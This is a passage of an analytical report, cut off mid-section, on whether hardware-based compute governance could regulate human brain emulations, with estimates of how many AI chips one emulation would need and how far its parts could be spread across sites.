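# Whether Compute Governance Would Work on Brain Emulation Hardware

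## The four properties that make AI computing governable, and why emulations test them

"Compute" is the AI field's word for computing power, and compute governance is the practice of monitoring, allocating or restricting computing hardware to govern what people build or run on it. The idea developed around artificial intelligence because the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, and chips are easier to control than software. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but such an emulation would also be software that needs hardware, so governments might hope to control emulations the way some now try to control AI. Whether that would work depends on how much hardware an emulation needs, what kind it needs, and what the government wants to prevent.

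The term "compute governance" covers a wide range of policies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of the approach, includes policies on hardware for running AI models as well as for training them, and finds that the policies have little in common except that they act on hardware rather than software. American export controls on advanced chips are the best-known example.

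*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, makes the standard case for compute governance. It argues that control over chips gives a government three capacities. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance by making cloud companies report their largest customers or by keeping a register of high-end chips. Allocation is the ability to change who gets how much computing and for what, by subsidising or denying access. Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule. Proposals include cutting off a cloud customer and making chips that stop working when their licence expires.

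In their summary of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory investigation and that not every author endorses every claim. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but finds that the main policy instruments assume hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. The four properties are reasons to expect that compute governance could work on AI, but they don't show that it has worked.

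### The reasons behind the four properties

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find the hardware or notice its use. Sastry and colleagues argue that AI supercomputers are detectable because they are large. In early 2024, one held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. It filled a building the area of several football fields, and its owner needed permits and a power allocation before construction. Sastry and colleagues also caution that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which programs run in it.

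Excludability is how easily a regulator or owner can keep a given actor from having or using the hardware. Whoever holds a chip can shut others out, if only by unplugging it, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Files are harder to control because deleting the original does not remove copies that others have already downloaded. The American government's attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm failed.

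Quantifiability is how well a regulator can measure the hardware and its use, and compare both with a limit. Chips can be counted, and each has a known speed, memory capacity and communication bandwidth. The paper contrasts them with scientific talent, which nobody knows how to count.

The last property, supply concentration, is how few firms make the hardware or the tools and parts it depends on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly add supply.

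The four properties weaken at different rates as the installation gets smaller. Detectability is lost first, because a small cluster needs neither a huge building nor a special power line. Excludability still holds for a single chip, since its owner can lock others out. But it helps a regulator only where someone else, such as a cloud company or chip seller, controls the user's access, not where the user already owns the machine. Chips are still easy to count once an inspector knows where they are. Supply concentration holds up best, because small buyers depend on the same factories as large ones, but those factories also supply everybody else. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Because that share is so small, a regulator can control AI chips and leave the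 rest of computing alone, unless the activity of concern can also run on other chips.

### What the framework concedes about single copies

Training, the process in which an AI model learns from data, takes an enormous amount of computing once. Running a copy of the finished model, called inference, takes far less, "perhaps only a few dozen chips" for a large model, according to the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. They conclude that this makes it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a copy. The developer may have published the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), or thieves may have taken them, and the thieves may be criminals or foreign states that penalties do not deter.

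This is why they emphasize development. Rules about use alone would miss too many copies, so regulators must also act during development, when the hardware is large enough to detect. They grant that compute governance will be less effective against small deployments, especially once the weights are widely available, though it can still identify the actors with the most capacity to run models. For models that need little computing from the start, they say that controls could not reliably cover the hardware needed to create or run a few instances, and that society will need other policies. They even recommend exempting small-scale computing and consumer hardware, to protect privacy and limit the concentration of power.

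Their argument also addresses the fact that chips and algorithms improve, so the computing needed for any fixed level of AI ability falls every year and becomes harder to regulate. Their answer is that the most capable models will still need the most hardware, so regulators can govern those models even as they lose control of older ones. That works when the danger comes from having the most capable models, but it helps much less with an emulation of an ordinary human brain, which is a fixed target. Once scientists have settled how much detail an emulation needs, the computing requirement has no reason to grow, and each improvement in hardware makes the same emulation cheaper to run.

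### How someone would make an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory trace or report that there was none.

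The work falls into three stages.

1. Scan. Researchers record the activity of neurons in the living brain, then preserve the brain after death, slice or expand it, image it finely enough to see individual synapses, and trace the wiring from the images.
2. Fit a working model. They choose equations for neurons and synapses and adjust the parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings. Where there are no recordings they have to infer the parameters from structure, which leaves many of them loose.
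3. Run. A computer steps the model forward in time, feeds it sensory input and turns its output into behaviour, in a simulated body or a robot.

The field is a long way from emulating a human brain. Models of the whole fruit fly brain now predict some neural responses and the function of circuits for feeding and grooming. The largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully corrected neurons in it.

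The first two stages would be hard to hide. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Even with the best compression surveyed, a factor of 128, the project would have to store about 16 to 22 exabytes unless it discarded images as it went. The first human emulation would probably be as conspicuous as a large AI training run, and compute governance, or simply observing a huge scanning project, might well be of some use in governing it.

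A finished emulation is a file containing a wiring diagram, a set of parameters and a current state. Like a file of model weights, it costs a great deal to make and very little to copy, and it will run on any machine with enough memory and speed. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, treat fast and exact reproduction as a basic feature of software minds, "provided computer hardware is available". Once the first emulation exists, compute governance can work only through this need for hardware.

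An emulation is not exactly like a trained model. If it learns, it changes as it runs, so two copies become less alike. It might also be harder to detect in one respect. Sastry and colleagues point out that constant internet traffic helps to identify a cluster running AI models for customers. An emulation need not serve anyone and could live in a simulated room with no outside connection, so it might lack the traffic that helps to reveal a commercial AI model on the same chips.

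### The claim in steps

The claim that emulations would escape compute governance can now be put in order.

1. A new copy needs no training run. Whoever has one emulation can make another by copying a file, so controls on development touch the first emulation and perhaps none of the later ones.
2. The running compute of one copy is modest. It fits on a single machine or a small cluster.
3. The hardware is common and divisible. A person can buy it without attracting notice, or spread the emulation over several sites or many ordinary computers.
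4. Therefore hardware gives a regulator no lever.

Step 1 is close to true by definition, and the nearest real precedent for its consequences is the spread of published AI weights. Step 2 is an empirical question, and almost all of the argument depends on it. The evidence comes from hardware calculations and from measurements of the largest brain simulations run so far. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by Gwern, cites estimates ranging from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second, depending mostly on how much biological detail the model includes. Evidence on step 3 comes from network speeds, the record of chip controls, and the markets for chips and memory. Step 3 also depends on step 2, since an emulation that needs a thousand tightly linked chips is neither common nor easy to divide.

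The conclusion in step 4 does not follow from the first three steps alone. Even if a regulator could not see the hardware from outside, monitoring technology might reveal the work in some other way, and economic pressure might concentrate emulations in large data centres even though nothing required them to run there. Step 4 also assumes that a control is useless if it misses a single copy.

### One hidden copy or a large population

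That assumption fits only one of two regulatory aims. The single-copy aim is to prevent or find even one unauthorised emulation. The population aim is to limit or allocate the total number and speed of emulations.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims about a society that includes digital minds, gives an example of each aim. For the single-copy aim, the example is a mind that someone creates, imprisons and severely mistreats inside a computer, where nobody can see it. Even one such case is a grave wrong, so a regime that catches 99 percent of the hardware still fails a victim held on the other 1 percent. For the population aim, the example is minds that somebody mass-produces to support a cause. If copies can vote, whoever makes enough of them wins the election, so society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate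 the copying. A regime that misses a few copies can still achieve this second aim.

Rough arithmetic shows how far apart the two aims can be. Suppose, for illustration, that one emulation ran on 30 AI chips, in line with the "few dozen" for a large AI model. The 2024 paper gives 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip Nvidia system, so 30 chips would draw about 38 kilowatts, as much as a few dozen American homes. The chips would fit in a rented warehouse or a university basement. A million such emulations would need 30 million chips and 38 gigawatts, too much for anyone to assemble unnoticed. That is the power of about 380 data centres of 100 megawatts each, and the paper cites an estimate that the world had only about 140 of that size at the time.

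This reassurance depends on how much hardware each emulation needs. If the same emulation needed a thousand times less, a million of them would need only 38 megawatts and fit in a single large site. The population aim therefore depends on step 2 as much as the single-copy aim does, but with a much wider margin for error. Speed also matters, because an emulation running at ten times human pace uses roughly as much computing as ten running at normal pace, and a limit on total hardware would constrain both.

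The two aims also have different consequences for privacy. Bostrom and Shulman say that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of housing digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". They suggest that a digital inspector might audit a private machine and then discard its memories of everything except a crime, though they admit that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Sastry and colleagues, writing about AI, advise leaving private and consumer machines alone. If emulations could run on consumer hardware, a government could not follow that advice while pursuing the single-copy aim. It might be able to follow it while pursuing the population aim, as long as most emulations ran in large data centres.

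### What the existing literature leaves open

A short search found no published study that tests the four properties against emulation hardware. Bostrom and Shulman say control is needed but don't ask whether hardware would provide it. Other work on emulation covers different questions. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), for example, is about choosing the first person to upload.

Gwern's essay, from about 2012, comes closest. Gwern argues that states could delay emulation by regulating chip factories, because emulation requires enormous computing power and therefore continued progress in chips, which depends on a small number of very expensive factories. This reasoning relies on supply concentration, a decade before Sastry and colleagues named it, and it has some force as an argument about delay. But it concerns the years before emulations exist, and it assumes that they need more computing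 than the world's chips can yet supply. It barely addresses a finished emulation that runs on hardware people already own. Evidence on that case has to come from neuroscientists with supercomputers, AI engineers, customs officials and economists, who were all studying something else.

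## Calculated hardware needs of one emulation

The claim that emulations would escape compute governance assumes that one copy would need little hardware. The amount depends on its running compute, which is the computing needed to keep one finished emulation going. Nobody has run a human emulation, so estimates come from calculating how many operations one would require.

### Counting operations

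To estimate the computing power an emulation needs, a modeller picks equations for neurons and synapses and counts the arithmetic operations needed to advance one neuron and one synapse by one time step. The modeller multiplies each count by the number of neurons or synapses in the brain, adds the two totals, and multiplies the sum by the number of time steps in a second. The result is in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. A typical time step is a tenth of a millisecond, so the computer updates the whole brain 10,000 times for each second of activity.

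The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends mostly on which equations the modeller picks. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues take as their starting point, gives estimates from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. The usual unit for converting such figures into hardware is the H100-equivalent, equal to one Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain models use, so the range runs from about 15 chips to 15 quadrillion. Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought three levels of detail most plausible. AI Impacts (2015) lists the requirements for these levels as 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, or about 15,000, 150 million and 150 billion H100s.

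Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which may work nothing like a brain inside. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, finds 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and puts less than 10 percent on the requirement exceeding 10<sup>21</sup>. Fifteen H100s would supply the arithmetic for 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but an emulation has to reproduce the internal dynamics of one particular brain. Spread over 170 trillion synapses, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s leaves about six operations per synapse per second, while a model that updates every synapse at every step needs at least 10,000.

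Carlsmith also assumes that as much memory and communication is available as the arithmetic requires. For emulations, this assumption matters more than the arithmetic. He warns that readers therefore can't infer from his figures which actual computers would be adequate.

Zanichelli and colleagues work out a "moderately complex" case that is closer to what most people mean by an emulation. It divides each neuron into five connected compartments that obey the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track how ions flow through the cell membrane. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse has a pool of resources that spikes deplete and that then recovers. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, published the data behind the calculation, which comes to about 345 operations per neuron per step and 8 per synapse:

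- Neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or 209,000 H100s, and the synapses account for 98 percent of it. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, points out that one simple neuron model needs 13 operations per millisecond where Hodgkin-Huxley needs 1,200, and suggests that modellers may not need the ion currents to get the right behaviour. Using the simple model would cut the total by only 2 percent. But modelling each synapse as its own Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, as in one of Sandberg's calculations, would raise the total to about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, or three million H100s.

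An emulation could need more hardware than the moderate case estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out chemical signals that act across whole regions, the glial cells that surround neurons, and all long-term changes in synapses, so this emulation could not form a new memory. They also mention that a fully realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

Their comparison with existing hardware overstates its usable speed in one respect. They note that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, could theoretically reach 100 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about seven times what the moderate case needs. That peak comes from circuits called tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers. AI models consist largely of such multiplications, but brain models don't, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The cluster's ordinary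 arithmetic circuits would reach 6.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about half the requirement. Sandberg warned in 2016 that estimates of brain computing are full of comparisons between unlike operations, and here the two kinds of operation differ in speed by a factor of about fifteen.

### From every step to every spike

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes furthest in converting these counts into numbers of chips. It mainly argues that emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to help make AI safe. The chip figures come from an appendix that its author describes as rough estimates, less polished than the main text and mostly written by the AI model Claude. The figures call for caution, but the steps are simple enough to redo by hand.

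The post begins with clock-driven simulation, which updates every synapse at every time step. Reading the synapse data from memory is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The post assumes 16 bytes per synapse, all of which must be read 10,000 times a second, for a total of 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) per second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so the reading alone would take nine million chips. Even if reusing data removed nine tenths of the traffic, it would still take 900,000. The post's final estimate for a clock-driven emulation is 400,000 to one million H100s.

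Nearly all that work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, and no spike reaches a given synapse in more than 99.9 percent of the steps. Event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Between spikes, the synapse's variables decay along known exponential curves, so the computer can look up the time of the last spike, calculate exactly how far each variable has decayed since, and apply the new spike. By the post's count, this takes about 100 operations per spike, against 80,000 operations per second for a clock-driven synapse. Simulating the synapses therefore takes 800 times fewer operations at one spike per second, and about 270 times fewer at three.

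The saving for the whole emulation is much smaller, because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step. They would have little idle time to skip anyway, since a neuron with about 2,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets a new input about every half millisecond. The neurons therefore still need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which is over 90 percent of the new total. That total is 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a reduction of about 44-fold.

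Sending spikes between chips adds further overhead. The post has little evidence on how much, because the published benchmarks it uses cover networks that fit on one chip. It gives a range of 10-fold to 50-fold for the real saving and describes the lower end as easier to defend. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings from event-driven simulation. They caution that the bookkeeping can cancel out the gain in densely connected networks with many spikes, and that the software for running brain models on GPUs (chips such as the H100) mostly lacks event-driven methods.

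The post then adds long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, which roughly doubles both the computing and the data per synapse. It also stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which doubles the chip's speed and saves some memory. The result is about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which the post converts to 5,000 H100s. That conversion seems to count the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, and counting it once gives about 9,000. This does not affect the post's final answer, because memory requires more chips than either figure.

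### Memory sets the floor

Event-driven simulation reduces the arithmetic and the traffic but not the amount of data, because even a synapse that hasn't fired for an hour has to be stored. In the LessWrong post, one emulation that can learn needs about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes) of data, which would fill roughly 40,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes per chip.

The post's main estimate is 10,000 to 40,000, with 20,000 as the central figure. The steps so far support only the 40,000 figure. The two lower figures also assume pruning, which means deleting the weakest half to nine tenths of synapses. According to the appendix, nobody has validated pruning for biophysical brain simulations. The appendix also says that the variables that govern learning may need full 32-bit precision, which would increase the data to about 4.5 petabytes and the count to 56,000.

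A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. The number of chips needed is the number of synapses times the bytes stored for each, divided by the memory of one chip. Newer chips hold more than the H100, which dates from 2022. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, for example, has 288 gigabytes.

| Data per synapse | Total for 170 trillion synapses | H100s (80 GB) | Blackwell Ultra chips (288 GB) |
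|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 5.4 PB | 68,000 | 19,000 |
| 16 bytes | 2.7 PB | 34,000 | 9,400 |
| 4 bytes | 680 TB | 8,500 | 2,400 |
| 1 byte | 170 TB | 2,100 | 590 |
| 1 bit | 21 TB | 270 | 74 |

Sixteen bytes per synapse is enough for a four-byte address for the neuron it connects to and three four-byte variables for its current condition. A separate estimate in the LessWrong post is not much lower, at around 100 bits per synapse, or 2 petabytes in total, for the wiring data alone. Four bytes per synapse is extremely tight. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so four bytes can't hold a full address, let alone the strength of the connection, unless the programmer groups synapses so that most of the address is implied. The lowest storage figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 range, 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, is close to the four-byte total, at 625 terabytes or about 7,800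 H100s. The lowest arithmetic figure in the same roadmap needed only 15 H100s.

Simpler neuron models do not lower the minimum hardware requirement. If each of a neuron's five compartments has four variables of four bytes, all 86 billion neurons take about 7 terabytes, which fits on fewer than 100 H100s. Synapses take up nearly all the remaining memory. They are also the larger constraint on Hala Point, an experimental Intel machine whose circuits work event by event. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it holds over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but over 1,300 would be needed for the synapses.

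Step 2 of the claim, that one copy fits on a single machine or a small cluster, looks weak given these numbers. A large AI model might need a few dozen chips, but thirty H100s hold only 2.4 terabytes. That is about a ninth of a bit for each synapse in a human brain, too little for any program that keeps track of individual synapses. The smallest plausible installation has thousands of chips, and at 16 bytes per synapse one made of H100s would draw over 40 megawatts. However, all these counts assume that the data is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. An event-driven emulation reads its data far less often than a clock-driven one, so it might be able to use servers' ordinary memory, which is slower and much cheaper, and need far fewer chips.

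The floor could also be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues say that reliable synapse counts for whole brains are hard to obtain. Sandberg's 2016 calculations use 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, or 800 trillion synapses, nearly five times the 170 trillion assumed above. Storing that many synapses at 16 bytes each would fill the memory of 160,000 H100s.

Memory speed might also be a constraint, although according to the appendix, event-driven simulation removes it. By the appendix's figures, each spike arriving at a synapse moves 64 bytes, and because these bytes are scattered around the memory, the chip achieves only 10 to 30 percent of its peak speed. This traffic would occupy 12,000 to 36,000 H100s at an average of one spike per second, and 36,000 to 109,000 at three. Sandberg cites research on the brain's energy supply which implies that the average can't be much above three.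 Near that limit, memory speed could require more chips than memory size does, and chips with larger memories would help only if they were also faster.

Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, which leaves the chips with spare computing capacity. The LessWrong post calculates that the 20,000 H100s needed to hold its central case could run that emulation at up to about five times human speed, without the extra chips that five separate emulations would need. At ten times human speed, the neuron updates alone would take longer than the time available for each step. A regulator who limits hardware therefore limits the number of copies more tightly than the amount of thinking they do. A limit expressed in FLOP/s, the usual measure in AI policy, would be a poor way to limit the number of copies, because two clusters with equal FLOP/s could hold very different numbers of emulations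 if one had more memory per chip.

For now, these figures are reassuring for the population aim. The post uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations at 20,000 H100s each. The figures are less reassuring for the single-copy aim, because any large AI company and some governments already have enough chips for one copy. The American government's supercomputer El Capitan has more than 5.4 petabytes of HBM, enough for two copies at 16 bytes per synapse.

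### What would break the floor

Hardware improvements only gradually reduce the minimum hardware needed for one emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed of the leading Japanese machine of 2004, but only 540 times the memory. A sudden drop would require storing much less about each synapse, or not storing synapses at all.

Simulations can sometimes save memory in a way that emulations cannot. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections of a brain-sized model, had his computer regenerate them at every time step. This is possible when a formula produces the wiring, but an emulation needs the wiring of a particular person, which has to be stored in some form.

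Pruning, an ordinary compression method, might reduce the hardware needed by a factor of two to ten, if it works. Even a tenfold reduction from 34,000 H100s would leave 3,400. The LessWrong post notes that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so moment-to-moment activity seems to tolerate a good deal of damage. But it also notes that learning and personality respond to quite small molecular changes, such as those that common psychiatric drugs cause. A pruned emulation might therefore hold a conversation but become a noticeably different person over the following months.

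Distillation, in which engineers train a small neural network to imitate a larger system, is the bigger threat to the memory floor. Researchers have done something similar for single neurons. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2019) describes how Ujfalussy and colleagues fitted a simplified model of a neuron's branches to a highly detailed one and got very similar activity. This makes neurons easier to simulate, but synapses take up most of the memory. Getting below the floor would require a network that imitates whole brain regions, or the whole person, without representing each synapse.

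One reason to think this possible is Carlsmith's estimate. If 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, a synapse-by-synapse emulation does hundreds of times more arithmetic than the tasks require, even after the event-driven savings. Another reason is a 1986 estimate by Thomas Landauer, mentioned by Sandberg, that a person may learn only about a gigabit over a lifetime. The wiring data comes to about 17 million times that. If Landauer were right, and if everything else about a brain were common to all humans or predictable from a few measurements, a person might be stored as a modest file added to a standard model of a human. The LessWrong post assumes instead that a vast amount of the wiring reflects individual experience, which only a scan can reveal. Neither position has been tested on a human brain, and the hardware floor depends on which is closer to the truth.

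The post tries to estimate how far distillation could go but doesn't arrive at a useful range. Its guess is that engineers could distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour with fairly little compute. How a person's beliefs and memories develop over years is much harder to distil, since the small network can only learn this from long runs of the full emulation. The network learns far faster if it can train on the spikes passing between brain regions, and not just on what the person says and does, because each second of the full emulation then gives it much more to learn from.

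If distillation succeeded completely, the result might be no bigger than a frontier AI model, which the post assumes needs 8 to 16 H100s. It might no longer be an emulation, only a simulation that matches the person's behaviour. That would hardly matter to someone who wants cheap labour or a million loyal voters. But if the concern is mistreatment, it matters a great deal whether the distilled version can suffer, which hardware calculations can't determine.

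### The computing that comes before the first copy

Copying an existing emulation requires no training run, but turning a preserved brain into a working emulation could take as much computing as training a large AI model, or far more.

The first step is reconstruction, in which software assigns each voxel (three-dimensional pixel) of a brain scan to a neuron. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain yields about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels. If the software used 100,000 operations per voxel, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The American government's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report any training run that exceeded this number. According to the LessWrong post, the computing for this step should still cost little compared with the microscopes.

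Researchers also need to know how synapses change with experience, which they could study by simulating the molecules inside a synapse. The post starts from a published simulation of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took around 2,400 hours on one processor core. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more kinds of molecule, so the post multiplies that computation by 1,000 to 100,000 to get 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations for one virtual experiment. Ten thousand such experiments would take 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> operations, and a million would take up to 10<sup>30</sup>. At the post's rates, even the smallest of these programmes would need more than 11,000 H100s running for a year.

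This range is very uncertain because it extrapolates from one benchmark, nobody knows how many experiments would be enough, and better algorithms might enormously reduce the computing needed. Researchers could also avoid most of this computing by growing real neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining the results under a microscope. According to the post, each physical experiment would be 1,000 to 10,000 times cheaper than a simulation at current costs, although each simulation yields more information. A regulator who watched only for large computing jobs would then miss this stage, but might notice the laboratories, since a million physical experiments in a year would take about 60 microscopes and $100 million.

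The last task is fitting the model to recordings from the living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate how much computation this takes, saying that it varies too much with the model, the recordings and the method, and that the field has no standard benchmarks for it. Fitting a whole-brain model means running it repeatedly and correcting the errors, so the computation needed grows with the amount of brain activity simulated. At the moderate case's 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would simulate 83 days of brain activity. A method that had to try thousands of settings on the entire brain would use that up quickly, but one that fitted neurons or small circuits separately might need much less.

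Distillation would also require a lot of computation. Under the LessWrong post's central assumptions, an emulation running at five times human speed would need 20,000 H100s for about ten weeks to produce one subjective year of training material. The people most likely to make a small emulation would therefore have to run a large one first.

These costs also differ between later emulations. According to the post, the field would plausibly have to work out the rules of learning only once, because most differences between people lie in their wiring. Emulating a second person would still require a scan and a reconstruction, but making a second copy of the first person would require neither. Someone who stole the file would therefore benefit from all the earlier work.

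The table below shows how much hardware one emulation would need at different levels of detail, assuming the data stays in fast memory. The last column compares each installation with the AI supercomputers of early 2024, which were hard to hide because they had tens of thousands of chips.

| Level of detail | H100s for one copy | Properties that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Any program that matches the brain's tasks, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (Carlsmith; not an emulation) | About 15, ignoring memory | Supply concentration; excludability only if the user still has to buy or rent the chips |
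| Distilled emulation the size of a frontier AI model (speculative) | 8–16 | The same |
| Individual synapses at 1 byte each (unproven compression) | 2,100 | Excludability, quantifiability and supply concentration; detectability doubtful |
| Individual synapses at 4 bytes each, with neurons of any simplicity | 8,500 | All four, with detectability the weakest |
| Moderate case, event-driven, unable to form new memories | 34,000 | All four |
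| Moderate case, event-driven, with long-term learning and no pruning | 40,000–56,000 | All four |
| Moderate case, clock-driven | 400,000–1 million | All four |
| The middle level from the 2008 workshop, at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s | 150 million | All four, but one copy would need more chips than the world has |

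## Whether one emulation could be split across sites or run on ordinary machines

Thousands of AI chips in one building are hard to hide. An emulation would be easier to hide if its owner could split it across several smaller sites or run it on ordinary servers that no AI regulation covers. Physics limits both options because the parts of a brain have to exchange signals on time. Estimates below without a cited source are this report's own calculations from rounded figures, and any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

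### Why spikes have deadlines

A spike takes time to travel along a neuron's output fibre and cross a synapse, and a simulation represents this time as a delay. Suppose neuron A fires and the delay to neuron B is 5 milliseconds. The computer that simulates B can run for 5 milliseconds of simulated time before it has to receive A's spike. If the spike arrives later than that, the computer will calculate B's voltage wrongly, and B may then pass the error on to thousands of other neurons.

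A computer can pause until a spike it needs arrives. A slow network therefore slows an emulation without making it less accurate, unless the emulation has to keep up with the physical world, for instance to control a robot.

The LessWrong post on emulation costs assumes that all the chips synchronise every 0.1 milliseconds before any of them starts the next step. Existing simulators can synchronise less often. According to *Simulation behavior*, part of the documentation for the widely used brain simulator NEST, the simulator also updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds by default. But the processes that share the work communicate only once per minimum delay, the shortest transmission delay in the network. No neuron can affect another sooner than that, so each process can safely work alone in the meantime.

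How much this helps depends on where the short delays are. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale multi-area model simulations* (Lober, 2024) describes a model of the macaque visual cortex in which delays between areas last milliseconds, while delays within an area can be as short as 0.1 milliseconds. A simulator that sets one schedule for the whole brain by the shortest delay would therefore have to synchronise about as often as the post assumes. The assumption is too strict for two distant regions, which could wait a few milliseconds between exchanges of spikes if the software gave them their own schedule.

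Software that does something like this already exists. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a network of 86 billion neurons on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their program sends the most urgent spikes first, then uses spare network capacity to send others early. Its messages had an average delay of 75.7 time steps and a minimum of one. If a step is the usual 0.1 milliseconds, the average message had 7.6 milliseconds to arrive.

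A program can also run ahead without waiting for spikes and correct itself later. In *OACM*, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested such a method on a model of the marmoset brain. When a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to an earlier state, recalculates, and sends "anti-spikes" to cancel any spikes that the neuron should not have sent. This made the simulation up to 1.4 times as fast as the simulator it was based on. The method would probably help much less over a long cable, because if every spike from the other site arrived late, the program would have to redo most of its work.

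### How far apart the parts could be

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the shortest delay between two parts of a brain is *d* milliseconds, those parts can run at sites connected by up to 200 × *d* kilometres of fibre and spikes will still arrive on time. Only the one-way travel time matters, because each site sends spikes without waiting for a reply.

The limit also depends on how fast the emulation runs. Its real-time factor, *R*, is the number of seconds of computing needed for one second of simulated brain activity. An emulation that runs ten times slower than a human brain has a real-time factor of 10, and each simulated millisecond gives the signal ten real milliseconds to travel:

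maximum fibre length ≈ 200 km × *d* × *R*

| Shortest delay between the parts | Five times human speed | Human speed | 100 times slower than human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 4 km | 20 km | 2,000 km |
| 1 ms | 40 km | 200 km | 20,000 km |
| 5 ms | 200 km | 1,000 km | 100,000 km |

These distances are upper bounds, since cables rarely run straight and the computers and switches use some of the available time. Sending spikes in batches leaves even less time for travel. If a program collects spikes for the whole minimum delay before sending them, no time is left for them to travel, so the computers must wait. The OACM paper by Feng and colleagues mentions a simulator called MONET that avoids this by exchanging spikes twice per minimum delay, so that one batch travels while the computers calculate the next. That schedule leaves half the delay for travel and would halve every distance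 in the table.

Even at the post's figure of 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running at human speed could physically be spread across a city.

### Splitting the brain between the hemispheres

The best place to split an emulation is where the fibres that cross are few and long. If each cerebral hemisphere ran at its own site, the split would cross the corpus callosum, the thick band of about 200 million fibres that connects them.

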